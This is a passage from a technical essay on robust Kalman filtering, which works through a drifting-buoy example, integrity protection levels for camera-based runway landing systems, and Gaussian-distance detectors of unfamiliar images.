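Kargin and colleagues put a single Wasserstein set around the joint distribution of all the disturbances on a track, so the disturbances can depend on each other in any way. For a track of T readings, the radius is ρ√T because the total squared size of the noise grows in proportion to T. A receiver that is always off by 1 metre in an unknown direction belongs to the set with ρ = 1. A filter with constant gain passes this offset straight into the buoy's estimate, so its worst-case mean squared error is at least 1.62 and the large bound is justified.

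On a track of fixed length, finding the filter means solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation over matrices. The program grows with the track and soon becomes too large for a tracker that has to run for days. Kargin and colleagues' main contribution is a steady-state version, which they say is the first for Wasserstein sets, with a proof that its error covariance stays bounded. The exact optimal filter would need infinitely many stored state variables, so they compute the best approximation of whatever size the designer chooses.

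Later work uses other distances and algorithms. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust State Estimation via System Level Synthesis* (2026) uses the Sinkhorn distance, a Wasserstein distance with an added entropy term, and proves that after k iterations its algorithm is within a constant times 1/(k + 2) of the optimal cost. This bound applies to the computation, and the resulting filter still depends on the true noise distribution lying inside the set.

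Kargin and colleagues assume correct equations of motion but note that a designer can treat errors in them as part of the disturbances. This works only while the errors stay small. With the imaginary spring that pulls the buoy 1 per cent of the way back to a marker, the extra disturbance is proportional to the buoy's distance from the marker. A freely drifting buoy wanders without limit, so this disturbance eventually leaves any set of the form ρ√T.

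### Giving bad readings less weight

A filter can ignore a bad reading if its noise model allows for one. Michael Walsh of the US Naval Undersea Warfare Center derives such a filter in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering*. In his model, each reading has Gaussian noise with its own unknown variance, drawn from an inverse gamma distribution with parameters α and β and a long tail of large values. Averaging over the unknown variance gives a Student t distribution, whose tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's.

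For the buoy, one update goes as follows.

1. Take the prediction as a trial estimate.
2. Compute the miss u, which is the reading minus the trial estimate, and set the noise variance for this reading to (u²/2 + β)/(α + ½).
3. Make an ordinary Kalman update from the prediction with that variance, which gives a new trial estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

A large miss produces a large noise variance and so a small gain. Walsh sets α and β from the largest noise variance the designer expects and the small probability of exceeding it. With α = β = 1, the buoy's noise variance has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 100. The table compares this filter with the ordinary one, both starting from a prediction variance of 1.618.

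| Innovation | Gaussian update moves the estimate by | Heavy-tailed update moves it by | Noise variance assigned to the reading | Claimed variance after the heavy-tailed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.24 m | 1.33 m | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 5 m | 3.09 m | 1.10 m | 5.7 | 2.07 |
| 15 m | 9.27 m | 0.33 m | 72 | 1.65 |

The filter treats small surprises almost as usual. The 15-metre surprise moves the estimate less than the 2-metre one does, and the result is close to ideal. A filter given the correct error variance for this bad reading, 50.5, would move the estimate by 0.47 metres.

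Unlike in a Kalman filter, the claimed variance now depends on the reading. It is higher after the reading that differs from the prediction by 5 metres than before it, because either the receiver or the prediction could be at fault. Walsh gets this increase from a correction term for the unknown noise variance. Without that term, the variance would come from the last Kalman update in the loop and would be too small.

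### When robust filters lose the target

Walsh tested his filter in simulation against the Kalman filter and three other robust filters. The filters tracked an object moving across a plane at nearly constant velocity, using position readings with an ordinary noise variance of 100 in each direction. Each of three experiments had 1,000 trials of 600 readings. In the first, the noise was Gaussian. In the second, one reading in ten had an error drawn uniformly from −600 to 600 units. In the third, the noise followed a Student t distribution.

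Walsh counted a track as lost if, at any reading after the first 150, the filter's squared error exceeded the Kalman filter's largest squared error at that reading across all trials. This criterion is lenient because the Kalman filter does very badly with outliers.

| Robust filter | Lost tracks, Gaussian noise | Lost tracks, evenly spread outliers | Lost tracks, Student t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
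| Probabilistic data association, which weighs the chance that a reading is clutter | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Outlier test, which raises the assumed noise for readings beyond three sigma | 0 | 3 | 28 |
| Another heavy-tailed filter, which uses variational inference | 0 | 2 | 36 |
| Walsh's filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robust filters failed mostly when the outliers did not follow the distribution the filters assumed. In the Student t experiment, every filter except Walsh's underestimated its error variance, and Walsh notes that this overconfidence can lead to divergence. A Student t distribution produces many moderately bad readings, which fit neither the narrow noise distribution assumed for good readings nor the wide one assumed for outliers. A filter that accepts them as good probably computes too small a variance for a wrong estimate and then discounts the readings that would correct it, much as Hitomi's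 software did. The start of the track added to the problem because each filter took its first position and velocity from only two readings.

The noise in that experiment had exactly the form that Walsh's own filter assumes, which gave it an advantage. With the evenly spread outliers, its computed variance was correct once it had settled, but its errors were larger than those of the data association filter and the outlier test. With Gaussian noise, it was clearly less accurate than the Kalman filter, while the data association filter was almost as accurate. Walsh's accuracy comparison also excludes every trial in which any filter diverged, which makes the filters that lost tracks look better than they were.

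### Bad readings and real manoeuvres

A filter that discounts surprising readings will also discount those caused by a real change in the object's motion. Suppose a passing ship tows the buoy 15 metres between two readings, and there is no other noise. The first reading afterwards looks exactly like the receiver error in the earlier example, so the heavy-tailed filter again moves its estimate by only 0.33 metres. The table shows how the filters compare.

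| Filter for the buoy | Shift caused by one bad 15 m reading | Error five readings after a real 15 m move |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman, gain 0.618 | 9.3 m | 0.1 m |
| H-infinity, γ² = 1.1 | 11.9 m | less than 0.01 m |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.64 m | 7.7 m | 0.4 m |
| Heavy-tailed, α = β = 1 | 0.3 m | 10.1 m |

Each reading that disagrees with the prediction raises the heavy-tailed filter's reported variance, from 1.65 after the first to 8.0 after the fifth, and the filter catches up with the buoy at the seventh. A filter with a fixed gate and a small process noise might never catch up. But a collision-avoidance system could hardly take seven readings to detect that the car ahead has braked.

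Some filters allow for heavy-tailed noise in the motion as well as in the readings. Even then, a single surprising reading could come from either source, and only later readings can distinguish them. Walsh's filter doesn't allow for sudden moves. His simulated object moved at nearly constant velocity, so the lost-track counts don't show how well any of the filters would track an object through a manoeuvre.

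An engineer who expects manoeuvres can give the tracker several models of motion and let it switch between them. Karimi, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of mismatch error in randomly switching linear state-space models*, calculate in advance how much accuracy a single-model filter loses when the object changes its mode of motion. Their method requires the probability of each switch and an estimate of how often the tracker detects the right mode. Practical switching filters are approximations, because an exact one would have to consider every possible sequence of modes, and two modes give more than a million sequences after 20 steps.

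### Estimating the noise during operation

An adaptive filter estimates Q and R while it runs and recomputes its gain accordingly. For the buoy it can use the differences between successive readings. Each difference contains one movement and two receiver errors, so its variance is C₀ = q + 2r. Neighbouring differences share one receiver error with opposite signs, so their covariance is C₁ = −r. Hence

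r = −C₁ and q = C₀ + 2C₁.

In *Riemannian Trust-Region Based Adaptive Kalman Filter with Unknown Noise Covariance Matrices*, Moghe, Akella and Zanetti (2021) use a more general form of this method for systems that have several components and equations that may change over time. They prove that the estimated Q and R converge to the true values if the noises are Gaussian, independent over time and of each other, and have constant covariances. The system's behaviour must also vary enough to determine Q and R. Otherwise, as with Mehra's method, the data may not determine Q. They also prove that the filter stays stable even if the estimates never converge.

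The estimate can take many readings to converge. If the buoy drifts very slowly, with q = 0.01 and r = 1, the formula applied to 100 differences estimates q with a standard error of 0.28. Almost half the estimates are then negative, although a variance cannot be. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 80,000 readings, or 56 days at one a minute. Moghe and colleagues avoid negative estimates by searching only among valid covariance matrices, but searching cannot add information to the readings.

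The method can distinguish a bad reading from a real move, but only afterwards. A single reading that is 15 metres out produces two large differences of opposite sign. Over 100 differences, this raises the estimate of r by 2.25 and does not change the estimate of q. A real 15-metre move produces only one large difference, which adds the 2.25 to the estimate of q instead.

But by then the bad reading has already moved the estimate by 9.3 metres, and the higher r lowers the gain for all the good readings in the same window. Adaptive filters are better suited to lasting changes in noise, such as those caused by salt on the antenna, than to isolated bad readings.

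### An adaptive filter with the wrong model

The convergence proof requires a correct model. de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2021) tested *Viking*, an adaptive filter, on data for which the model was badly wrong. Most adaptive filters insert their current best estimates of the variances into the usual Kalman equations. Viking also tracks how uncertain those variances are, and is designed to take smaller steps when the process noise is uncertain.

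De Vilmarest and Wintenberger tested Viking in a misspecified experiment. Two hidden states evolved independently, and a coin toss decided which of them produced each observation, but Viking's model had only one state. They compared Viking with an earlier adaptive filter that estimates the covariances from a sliding window of recent data. They ran 1,000 time steps and measured the mean squared forecast error over the second half.

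The version of Viking with a separate variance for each state component forecast better than the comparison filter on the misspecified data, whether the inputs were independent over time or drifted. When the model was correct, it forecast better only with drifting inputs and did poorly with independent ones. Both filters used the settings that performed best in hindsight, so neither would do quite as well in practice.

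de Vilmarest and Wintenberger had expected some loss with a correct model. Viking never becomes certain of the process noise, so it doesn't approach the ordinary Kalman filter however much data it sees. They consider this a reasonable price for robustness. Their comparison measures forecast error only, though, and a filter can forecast well with a claimed variance that is far too small.

### Training the filter on recorded tracks

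If an engineer has recordings with the true positions, from a more accurate sensor or a simulation, a learning algorithm can use them to tune the filter. KalmanNet (Revach et al., 2022) keeps the Kalman filter's predict and update steps but uses a recurrent neural network, instead of Q and R, to calculate the gain. The network takes in recent innovations and recent changes in the estimate, and carries a memory from one step to the next. Training adjusts the network to reduce the mean squared error on the recorded tracks.

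A learned gain can vary with the innovations, so a filter that uses one could learn to give little weight to a reading 15 metres from its prediction. It would learn this only if the training tracks contained bad readings. If they contained no real 15-metre moves, it could learn to ignore those moves too.

Neural filters have often beaten Kalman filters in published comparisons. Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, argue that many of these comparisons were unfair. They had built a neural filter for a Doppler radar, which measures a target's position and the speed at which it approaches or recedes. The neural filter clearly beat a Kalman filter whose Q and R came from the usual estimates of the noise. But they had optimized only the neural filter's parameters to reduce its error.

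They therefore trained Q and R with the same kind of gradient-based optimisation, using a parameterisation that keeps both matrices valid. The trained Kalman filter made smaller errors than the neural one in both radar benchmarks, and the tests included targets with accelerations outside the training range. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021) had already reported that a recurrent network's advantage disappeared once the Kalman filter was optimised.

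Greenberg and colleagues found ten studies, including the KalmanNet paper, that compared a trained network with a less thoroughly optimised Kalman filter. They did not test KalmanNet itself, so their result does not show whether its network adds anything. They say they are not arguing against nonlinear filters.

### Why the true noise can be the wrong setting

Training can improve on the true Q and R because the proof that the Kalman filter is optimal with them requires the rest of the model to be right as well. In a simplified radar problem, Greenberg and colleagues made the targets fly straight and gave the position readings ideal noise. The remaining error was in how the filter used the Doppler speed.

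A Doppler reading gives the speed along the line from the radar to the target, and the filter has only an estimate of that line. If a target 10 kilometres away is 100 metres to one side of its estimated position, the line is wrong by a hundredth of a radian. A target crossing at 300 metres a second then appears to have an extra 3 metres a second of approach speed. The filter's assumed Doppler noise needs to cover this error as well as the radar's own. Training raised the ratio of assumed Doppler noise to assumed position noise about thirteenfold, and the mean squared error fell from 152 to 84.

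The gains were smaller on two other tasks. The error fell by 18 per cent when the filter predicted where pedestrians in a video would be in the next frame, and by 10 per cent when it located a simulated car from laser measurements of a landmark. In the radar problem, giving the conventional method more data sometimes increased the error, because its noise estimates moved closer to values that were unsuited to the task.

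Training Q and R would not help the buoy whose receiver occasionally gives very bad readings. Its motion model is correct and its errors are independent, so the best constant gain is still 0.618 and a bad reading throws off the estimate as much as before. Training noise parameters can compensate for some model errors, but the filter remains linear in the innovation.

### The claimed variance of a trained filter

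Training a filter on squared error doesn't make its claimed variance correct. The buoy filter's gain depends only on the ratio of q to r, so q = r = 0.01 and q = r = 1 give the same estimates and the same squared error. But the claimed variance is 0.006 with the first pair and 0.618, the actual variance, with the second.

Greenberg and colleagues similarly found that, in the simplified radar problem, where the targets had no process noise, multiplying the whole learned R by a constant left the errors unchanged. The learned position variances were about a third of the true ones, and multiplying R by about 3 made them match. They were concerned with accuracy, which the scale of R doesn't affect here. But an engineer who used such a filter's claimed variance to set a gate or an alarm would be relying on a number that training had barely constrained.

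A network that produces only the gain has the same problem, because the gain alone does not determine the error variance. In the buoy filter, the claimed variance is the gain times r, so a gain of 0.618 can go with an error variance of 0.618 for a receiver with r = 1 or 6.18 for one with r = 10.

Training requires the true states, so the engineer can also use them to correct the claimed variance. The average NEES on tracks set aside from training shows by what factor that variance is wrong, and scaling Q, R and the starting covariance by that factor corrects the average without changing the estimates. The engineer can instead train on the likelihood of the true states, which penalises a wrong variance as well as a wrong estimate. Either correction is valid only for conditions like those in the recordings. If salt later coats the buoy's antenna, the actual error variance rises but the claimed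 variance does not change.

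## A neural network as the position sensor of a landing aircraft

Civil aviation requires a bound on the position error in addition to an accurate stated variance. The bound must hold even when a sensor has failed and nobody has noticed. Satellite navigation provides such a bound, and engineers are now trying to provide one for neural networks that find a runway in camera images.

An aircraft's satellite receiver measures its distance to several satellites and computes a position from them. It also computes a protection level, a distance that the position error should have only a very small probability of exceeding, even allowing for undetected faults. Each operation, such as an approach to land, has an alert limit, which is the largest safe position error. The crew can use the system if the protection level is below the alert limit. Otherwise, the system counts as unavailable and the crew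 relies on other instruments. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* that an overcautious protection level is safe but makes the system unavailable more often.

The dangerous case is when the error exceeds the alert limit while the system still counts as available. In aviation, this is called hazardous misleading information, and its probability is the integrity risk.

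### Checking measurements against each other

The bound depends on having redundant measurements. Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM) uses more distance measurements than it needs to compute the position and checks whether they agree. Gating instead compares a reading with a prediction, and on Hitomi the prediction was wrong.

Suppose the drifting buoy carries three receivers with independent Gaussian errors of variance 1, and an engineer estimates its position by averaging their readings. The engineer allows a total integrity risk of 1 in 100,000, half for ordinary noise and half for faults, and believes that each receiver is faulty with probability 1 in 10,000. The method that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues use then gives the protection level in four steps.

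1. Set the alarm. With healthy receivers, the sum of the squared deviations of the three readings from their average follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. It exceeds 23.0 once in 100,000 cases, which the engineer accepts as the false-alarm rate.
2. Find the largest fault that the check might miss. Some receiver is faulty in 3 cases out of 10,000, and faults may use up 5 in a million of the risk, so the check may miss one fault in 60. It misses a fault of 8.4 metres about that often.
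3. Turn the fault into a position error. One receiver that is 8.4 metres out moves the average by 2.8 metres.
4. Add the noise. The average has a standard deviation of 0.58 metres, and Gaussian noise exceeds 4.56 standard deviations, or 2.6 metres, five times in a million.

The protection level is therefore 5.4 metres, so the operator can use the position if the alert limit is 10 metres but not if it is 5 metres.

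This check can only detect disagreement between the receivers. If all three are off by 20 metres in the same direction, their average is also off by 20 metres, but their deviations from it do not change. If faults could occur in any combination, the protection level would be infinite. RAIM therefore covers only a list of possible faults, on the assumption that all other combinations are too rare to matter.

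### Overbounding

The protection level also depends on the extreme tails of the error distribution, where engineers have little data. A Gaussian error is more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero, in either direction, about once in 10 million cases. If the error instead follows a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is that far from zero about once in 1,000 cases. The standard t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has a variance of 5/3, so 5.33 standard deviations correspond to a t value of 5.33 × √(5/3) = 6.88.

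| Distance from zero, in standard deviations | Share of Gaussian errors beyond it | Share of Student t errors beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| 5.33 | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

The distributions are almost the same at two standard deviations, so an engineer who checks only that a 95 per cent interval contains about 95 per cent of the errors would not notice that the risk at 5.33 standard deviations differs by a factor of 10,000.

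Aviation's usual remedy is overbounding. The engineer replaces the true error distribution with a Gaussian wide enough that the probability of an error beyond any size is at least as large as in the data. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) describes a Gaussian overbound, credited to DeCleene, as the smallest standard deviation that satisfies this condition. Unlike a heavy-tailed filter, which changes the estimate when a reading looks bad, an overbound can widen the stated error without changing the estimate.

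No Gaussian can overbound the whole Student t distribution, because the t distribution always has more probability far enough out in the tails. If the bound has to hold only down to a probability of 1 in 10 million, the Gaussian's standard deviation must be 6.6 times the true standard deviation. The noise part of the protection level grows by the same factor.

Engineers accept this drawback partly because a position error is a weighted sum of the errors in the distance measurements. If those errors are independent and their distributions are symmetric with a single peak, a Gaussian overbound on each gives a Gaussian overbound on the sum. *Jackknife ARAIM* treats this property as the basis for turning a requirement on the position into requirements on each measurement. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) notes that a bound closer to the real errors lowers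 the protection level. One alternative it describes has a narrow Gaussian core and wider tails.

### Finding the runway in an image

A camera could guide a landing aircraft without satellite signals, which an attacker can jam, or radio transmitters at the airport. In the usual design, a neural network finds the four corners of the runway in the image. The corners' real coordinates are known, so a solver can search for the aircraft position and orientation (the pose) that would put the corners where the network found them. The corners give eight pixel coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for a consistency check, as with the three receivers.

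Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network that also predicts its own error. For each pixel coordinate it gives a position and a standard deviation σ. Apart from constants, the training loss for a coordinate with error e is

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

The first term penalises a small σ when the error is large, and the second penalises a large σ when the error is small. The average loss over similar images is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error.

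Valentin and colleagues trained and tested the network on LARD, a public dataset with labelled runway corners. It consists of Google Earth images and some real landing footage, according to *LARD 2.0* (2026). On 1,261 validation images, the three versions of the network had mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. The predicted standard deviations were close to correct but slightly too small, and they suggest raising each by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

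That correction has little effect in the middle of the distribution but matters in the tails. If the true standard deviations are 1.2 times the predicted ones, the check's statistic is 1.44 times too large on average. A threshold meant to give one false alarm in 100,000 images then gives one in about 3,000. Errors exceed a noise allowance about 140 times in a million instead of the intended five.

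The RAIM-style check projects the known corners back into the image from the estimated pose. It then divides the remaining differences by their predicted standard deviations and compares the sum of their squares with a chi-square distribution. On the validation images, the statistic closely followed the expected distribution.

To simulate a fault, they shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres and recomputed the statistic for every image. The statistic clearly separated the faulty cases from the healthy ones. This is encouraging, but they tested only one kind and size of fault and reported no detection or false-alarm rates.

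### Protection levels for the camera

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, added protection levels. They simulated a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with independent Gaussian noise of one pixel in each coordinate. The allowed integrity risk was 1 in 100,000, and each corner had a fault probability of 1 in 10,000.

At 2 kilometres from the runway, the protection level was over 700 metres along the direction of flight and between 24 and 52 metres for sideways position and height. A camera looking almost straight down the runway measures distance poorly, because moving forward and tilting the nose shift the runway's corners in the image in nearly the same way.

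If another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, the solver only has to estimate the three position coordinates. The protection level then falls below 140 metres along the direction of flight, to about 2.5 metres sideways and to about 6 metres in height. But the calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact. A heading error of 0.05 degrees moves the line of sight by 1.7 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres, which is most of the sideways protection level.

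Using more points also lowers the level along the direction of flight. At 1 kilometre, with the orientation again unknown, it falls from over 400 metres with four corners to under 26 metres with 30 points along the runway edges. This assumes that the errors of the extra points are independent. If every pair of the 30 errors has a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their average is 0.23 times that of a single error, instead of 0.03 times.

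With four corners, the method can protect against a fault in only one corner at a time, because two bad corners leave four good pixel coordinates, too few to determine six unknowns. At the assumed fault rate, if faults are independent, the probability that two or more corners are faulty is a negligible 6 in 100 million or so. But if a tenth of all faults affected two corners at once, the probability would be about 4 in 100,000, four times the entire risk allowance.

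Faults in two corners at once are quite likely, because corners share edges. Valentin and colleagues simulated a fault that misplaces the far end of the runway, which moves two corners together, and they describe it as a common failure mode. Their check detected it, but detecting one double fault does not give a bound for all of them.

Even if faults are independent, no finite protection level exists when the fault rate for each corner is above about 1.3 per 1,000, because double faults alone then use up the risk allowance. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume a fault rate. Satellite fault rates come from historical monitoring, but no comparable record exists for networks that locate runway corners.

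### Errors that depend on the scene

The error of a learned sensor depends on what is in front of the camera. Part of this dependence is geometric, and the solver can calculate it. With the simulated camera, the near end of the runway is about 370 pixels wide at 1 kilometre and 180 at 2 kilometres. One pixel of error in that width changes the estimated distance by about 3 metres at 1 kilometre and 11 metres at 2 kilometres.

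The effects of glare, shadows and worn paint are harder to calculate. Suppose pixel errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels in nine images out of ten, and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 pixels in the remaining, difficult images. The standard deviation over all images is 0.79 pixels, so a limit of 5.33 standard deviations is 4.2 pixels. In the difficult images, 3.5 per cent of errors exceed this limit. Over all images the rate is 3.5 in 1,000, whereas a single Gaussian with the same overall standard deviation would give 1 in 10 million.

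A network that predicts the right standard deviation for each image removes this problem. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) report such predictions for an Airbus landing system, using more than a million real landing images, a far stronger basis than LARD. They left an already trained network unchanged and added outputs that predict a covariance for each corner, then corrected the scale on separate calibration data.

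On ordinary landing images, the Gaussian predictions matched the actual errors well. Klushyn and colleagues also tested the method on locating people's joints in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and there a Student t distribution fitted much better than a Gaussian. They kept the Gaussian for landing because the filter that receives the position is designed for one.

The position covariances were less accurate than the pixel covariances. Klushyn and colleagues attribute this to the conversion from pixels to metres, which uses a linear approximation that is poor at long range and assumes that the camera's calibration is exact.

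### Fog at Charlotte

The system performed worse on a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport, in conditions unlike its training data. The network failed in several frames, and its predicted covariances did not consistently reflect those failures. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a filter using those covariances would give the faulty readings too much weight.

Unfamiliar weather can also bias a network's estimates. If haze shifts a coordinate by two predicted standard deviations, the error exceeds the limit of 5.33 predicted standard deviations about 4 times in 10,000 instead of once in 10 million. Averaging 100 frames with independent noise makes this worse, because it cuts the predicted standard deviation to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias is now 20 predicted standard deviations.

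A consistency check helps only if the bias distorts the shape of the runway. A network that mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway could place all four corners consistently and pass the check. Valentin and colleagues note that their check weakens as the pixel errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can make a fault impossible to detect.

This can be misleading, as with the three receivers on the buoy. If the errors of each pair of receivers have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.58 to 0.97 metres, while the expected sum of squared deviations falls from 2 to 0.2. The receivers therefore agree more closely than independent ones would, even though their average is less accurate.

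### A hundred nearly identical frames

Valentin and colleagues' networks process 30 to 60 images a second. An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second moves only a metre or two between images, so whatever causes an error in one image is likely to cause an error in the next.

Suppose each frame gives an error of variance 1, and errors k frames apart have a correlation of 0.95 to the power k. The variance of the average over n frames is

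(1/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) · 0.95ᵏ], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

The average error over 100 frames has a variance of 0.31, whereas independent errors would give 0.01. The 100 frames, about two or three seconds of flight, therefore contain as much information as three independent ones. An engineer who assumes independence calculates a standard deviation of 0.1 and sets the limit at 5.33 standard deviations, or 0.53. The actual standard deviation is 0.56, so the error exceeds the limit about one time in three.

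Every error in this example is Gaussian with the right variance, so no overbound on single frames would reveal the problem. The 0.95 is only an illustration. Valentin and colleagues tested separate images, and Beyer Bruvik and colleagues simulated independent noise, so neither study measured the correlation between frames.

Klushyn and colleagues compute each position from a single image, without smoothing or tracking, because the filter that receives it assumes that errors are uncorrelated over time. This avoids adding correlation in the software, but the errors are still correlated because the images show the same runway in the same light.

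### Can an overbound cover a network?

An engineer could divide each pixel error by its predicted standard deviation and overbound the ratios. If the predictions are good, the ratios should have a similar distribution in easy and difficult images. The engineer would still need to check the bound separately for each range of distance and each type of light and weather, because a bound that holds for the pooled ratios can fail in one of these conditions.

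The first obstacle is the amount of data. If n independent cases contain no failure, an engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For a million independent images, that limit is about 3 in a million, which is 30 times as high as 1 in 10 million. Images from the same approach are not independent, so it is safer to use the number of approaches as n.

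Redundancy reduces the amount of data needed. Supporting a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent approaches without a fault, which seems feasible for a large manufacturer. Showing that double faults alone do not exceed the risk allowance of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 approaches without a double fault. In a system with four corners, evidence about shared faults therefore probably takes more data than evidence about the fault rate.

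The approaches must also resemble future ones. Valentin and colleagues split their images at random, so pictures of the same runway could appear in both training and validation. Their calibration result may therefore be too optimistic for an airport that is not in the training images. A satellite's clock error does not depend on which airport the aircraft is approaching, which is one reason overbounding suits satellites better.

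Overbounding could plausibly work for a fixed network, a fixed camera, a list of surveyed runways and a stated range of weather, with the bound set by the worst condition in that range. It would not cover fog that was absent from the data, so the aircraft would also need a way to detect when it has left the tested conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the stated operating conditions, those that look for inputs unlike the training data, and those that try to detect the network's own errors. It stresses that a network can succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones, so detecting unfamiliar images is not enough. Comparing the camera's position with a radio altimeter or satellite receiver would help catch errors on both kinds of image, because fog does not affect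 those instruments in the same way.

### What regulators ask for

Europe's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025. EASA presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act. They build on its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024) and cover both AI that assists people and AI that works together with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the separate fields of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

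In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operating domain. The evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, checks that the data are representative, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. A bound for each weather condition and distance would fit these requirements well. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about a network.

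The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is at a similar stage. Its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the roadmap separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting and might get worse. An overbound measured before deployment could apply only to learned AI, and the manufacturer would still need to recheck it after retraining the network.

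## Gaussian distance as a detector of unfamiliar images

A network that locates runways outputs a location for every image, even one unlike its training data. A common way to detect unfamiliar images is to measure how far an image's features, the numbers the network computes just before its output, lie from those of the training images. This method usually uses Mahalanobis distance, so it relies on a Gaussian error model much as a Kalman filter's alarm does.

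### One Gaussian per class

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard version for image classifiers, which works in four steps.

1. Collect features. Run the training images through the trained classifier and record the feature vector z of each.
2. Fit the Gaussians. Compute the mean μ_c of each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ from the deviations of all the images from their own class means.
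3. Score. For a new image, compute the squared distance to each class mean, (z − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_c), and keep the smallest.
4. Compare. Flag the image if that score is above a threshold.

The detector assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian and that every class has the same covariance. The second assumption partly compensates for limited data. A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries, while ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has little more than a thousand images per class. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this shortage as the reason for using one matrix for all classes.

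Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption from the classifier's last layer, a softmax, which turns weighted sums of the features into class probabilities. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes's rule gives probabilities of exactly this form, because the quadratic terms cancel in the ratio of any two class densities. The converse does not hold, because multiplying every class density by the same function of the features z leaves the softmax form intact, and they claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. A good classifier is therefore evidence of how the classes differ from one another, but it provides little evidence of how far an ordinary image can be from all of them, which the detector relies on.

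The early results were still good. Lee and colleagues took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the basic score caught 55 per cent of the house numbers, compared with 32 per cent for a detector based on the classifier's highest class probability. Perturbing each image slightly towards its nearest class and combining scores from several layers raised the detection rate from 55 to 96 per cent.

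### A chi-square threshold with a thousand features

If both assumptions held, the squared distance of a familiar image from its class mean would follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per feature, just as the NIS of a correct filter follows a chi-square distribution. A designer could then calculate the threshold from that distribution. But a small error in the assumed variances matters more as the number of features grows. The table shows what share of familiar images is flagged by a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of them when every true variance is 10 per cent above the assumed one.

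| Features | Chi-square threshold | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 23.2 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 136 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,107 | 44% |

With 1,000 features, the score is a sum of 1,000 terms whose random variations largely cancel. Its mean is 1,000 and its standard deviation is only 45, so the threshold is just 11 per cent above the mean. If the true variances are 10 per cent higher than assumed, the mean rises to 1,100, almost the threshold. If they are 20 per cent higher, the detector flags 96 per cent of normal images. If they are 10 per cent lower, it flags fewer than one in a million normal images and also misses more unfamiliar ones.

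Even if the features are exactly Gaussian, estimating a covariance matrix for 1,000 features from 11,000 images makes the scores of new images about 10 per cent too large on average. This error almost disappears with ImageNet's million images, but the features may still not be Gaussian.

### A wrong threshold and a wrong ranking

In the example with 1,000 features, every score is 10 per cent too large, so the ranking and the AUROC are unchanged, as with the buoy filter whose claimed variance was too small. Moving the threshold to the 99th percentile of the calibration images' scores, about 1,218, returns the false-alarm rate to about 1 per cent. The detector then catches as many unfamiliar images as one with the correct covariance.

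Other errors change the ranking. Suppose that half the classes are loose, with variances 20 per cent above the shared ones, and half are tight, with variances 20 per cent below. Familiar images then score around 1,200 in the loose classes and around 800 in the tight ones. If unfamiliar images lie nearest to tight classes and score around 1,000, they are more than five standard deviations above the average familiar score for a tight class, but below almost every score in the loose classes. The AUROC is therefore about 0.5, no better than guessing. A threshold that flags 5 per cent of familiar images would be about 1,270, so the detector would miss nearly every unfamiliar image.

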